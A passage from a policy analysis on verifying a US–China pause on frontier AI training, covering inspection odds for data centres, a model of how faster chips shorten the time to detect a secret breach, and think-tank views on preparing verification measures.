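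Defenders of verification reply that it doesn't have to make cheating impossible as long as it catches cheating in time. Large data centres and their power supplies are hard to hide, and governments could combine chip records with intelligence, audits and reports from employees. Even if inspectors visited only a random tenth of a company's declared sites each month, they would have a 72 per cent chance of visiting any particular site within a year. Their chance within six months would be 47 per cent, so a six-month training run at that site would be slightly more likely than not to escape them.

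A pause agreement also becomes harder to sustain as chips improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause that either the leader or the follower can break secretly. Gan assumes that the follower learns partly from the leader, and learns less as it catches up, so a paused leader stays ahead for longer than its lead suggests. But as computing power grows during the pause, a side that cheats needs less time to reach the frozen frontier, and the other side has less time to respond. In Gan's example, the agreement can hold for 18.9 months. That figure rests on assumed values and is not a forecast, but the mechanism is plausible. In the data-centre example above, chips ten times as fast would cut the hidden run from nearly eight years to about 290 days.

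Analysts disagree about whether the two governments should start work on verification now. The Institute for Progress wants Washington to use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and notes that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the ability to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Brookings would limit the dialogue to a modest exchange of technical practices and avoid anything like an arms-control deal. The Carnegie Endowment also prefers exchanges that help each country improve its own safety work. These positions are partly compatible, because engineers can test methods for checking chips or model evaluations before anyone agrees on a limit. If they wait for an agreement, it may have to begin without working equipment, and under Gan's assumptions the time available to detect a breach would already be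 shrinking.
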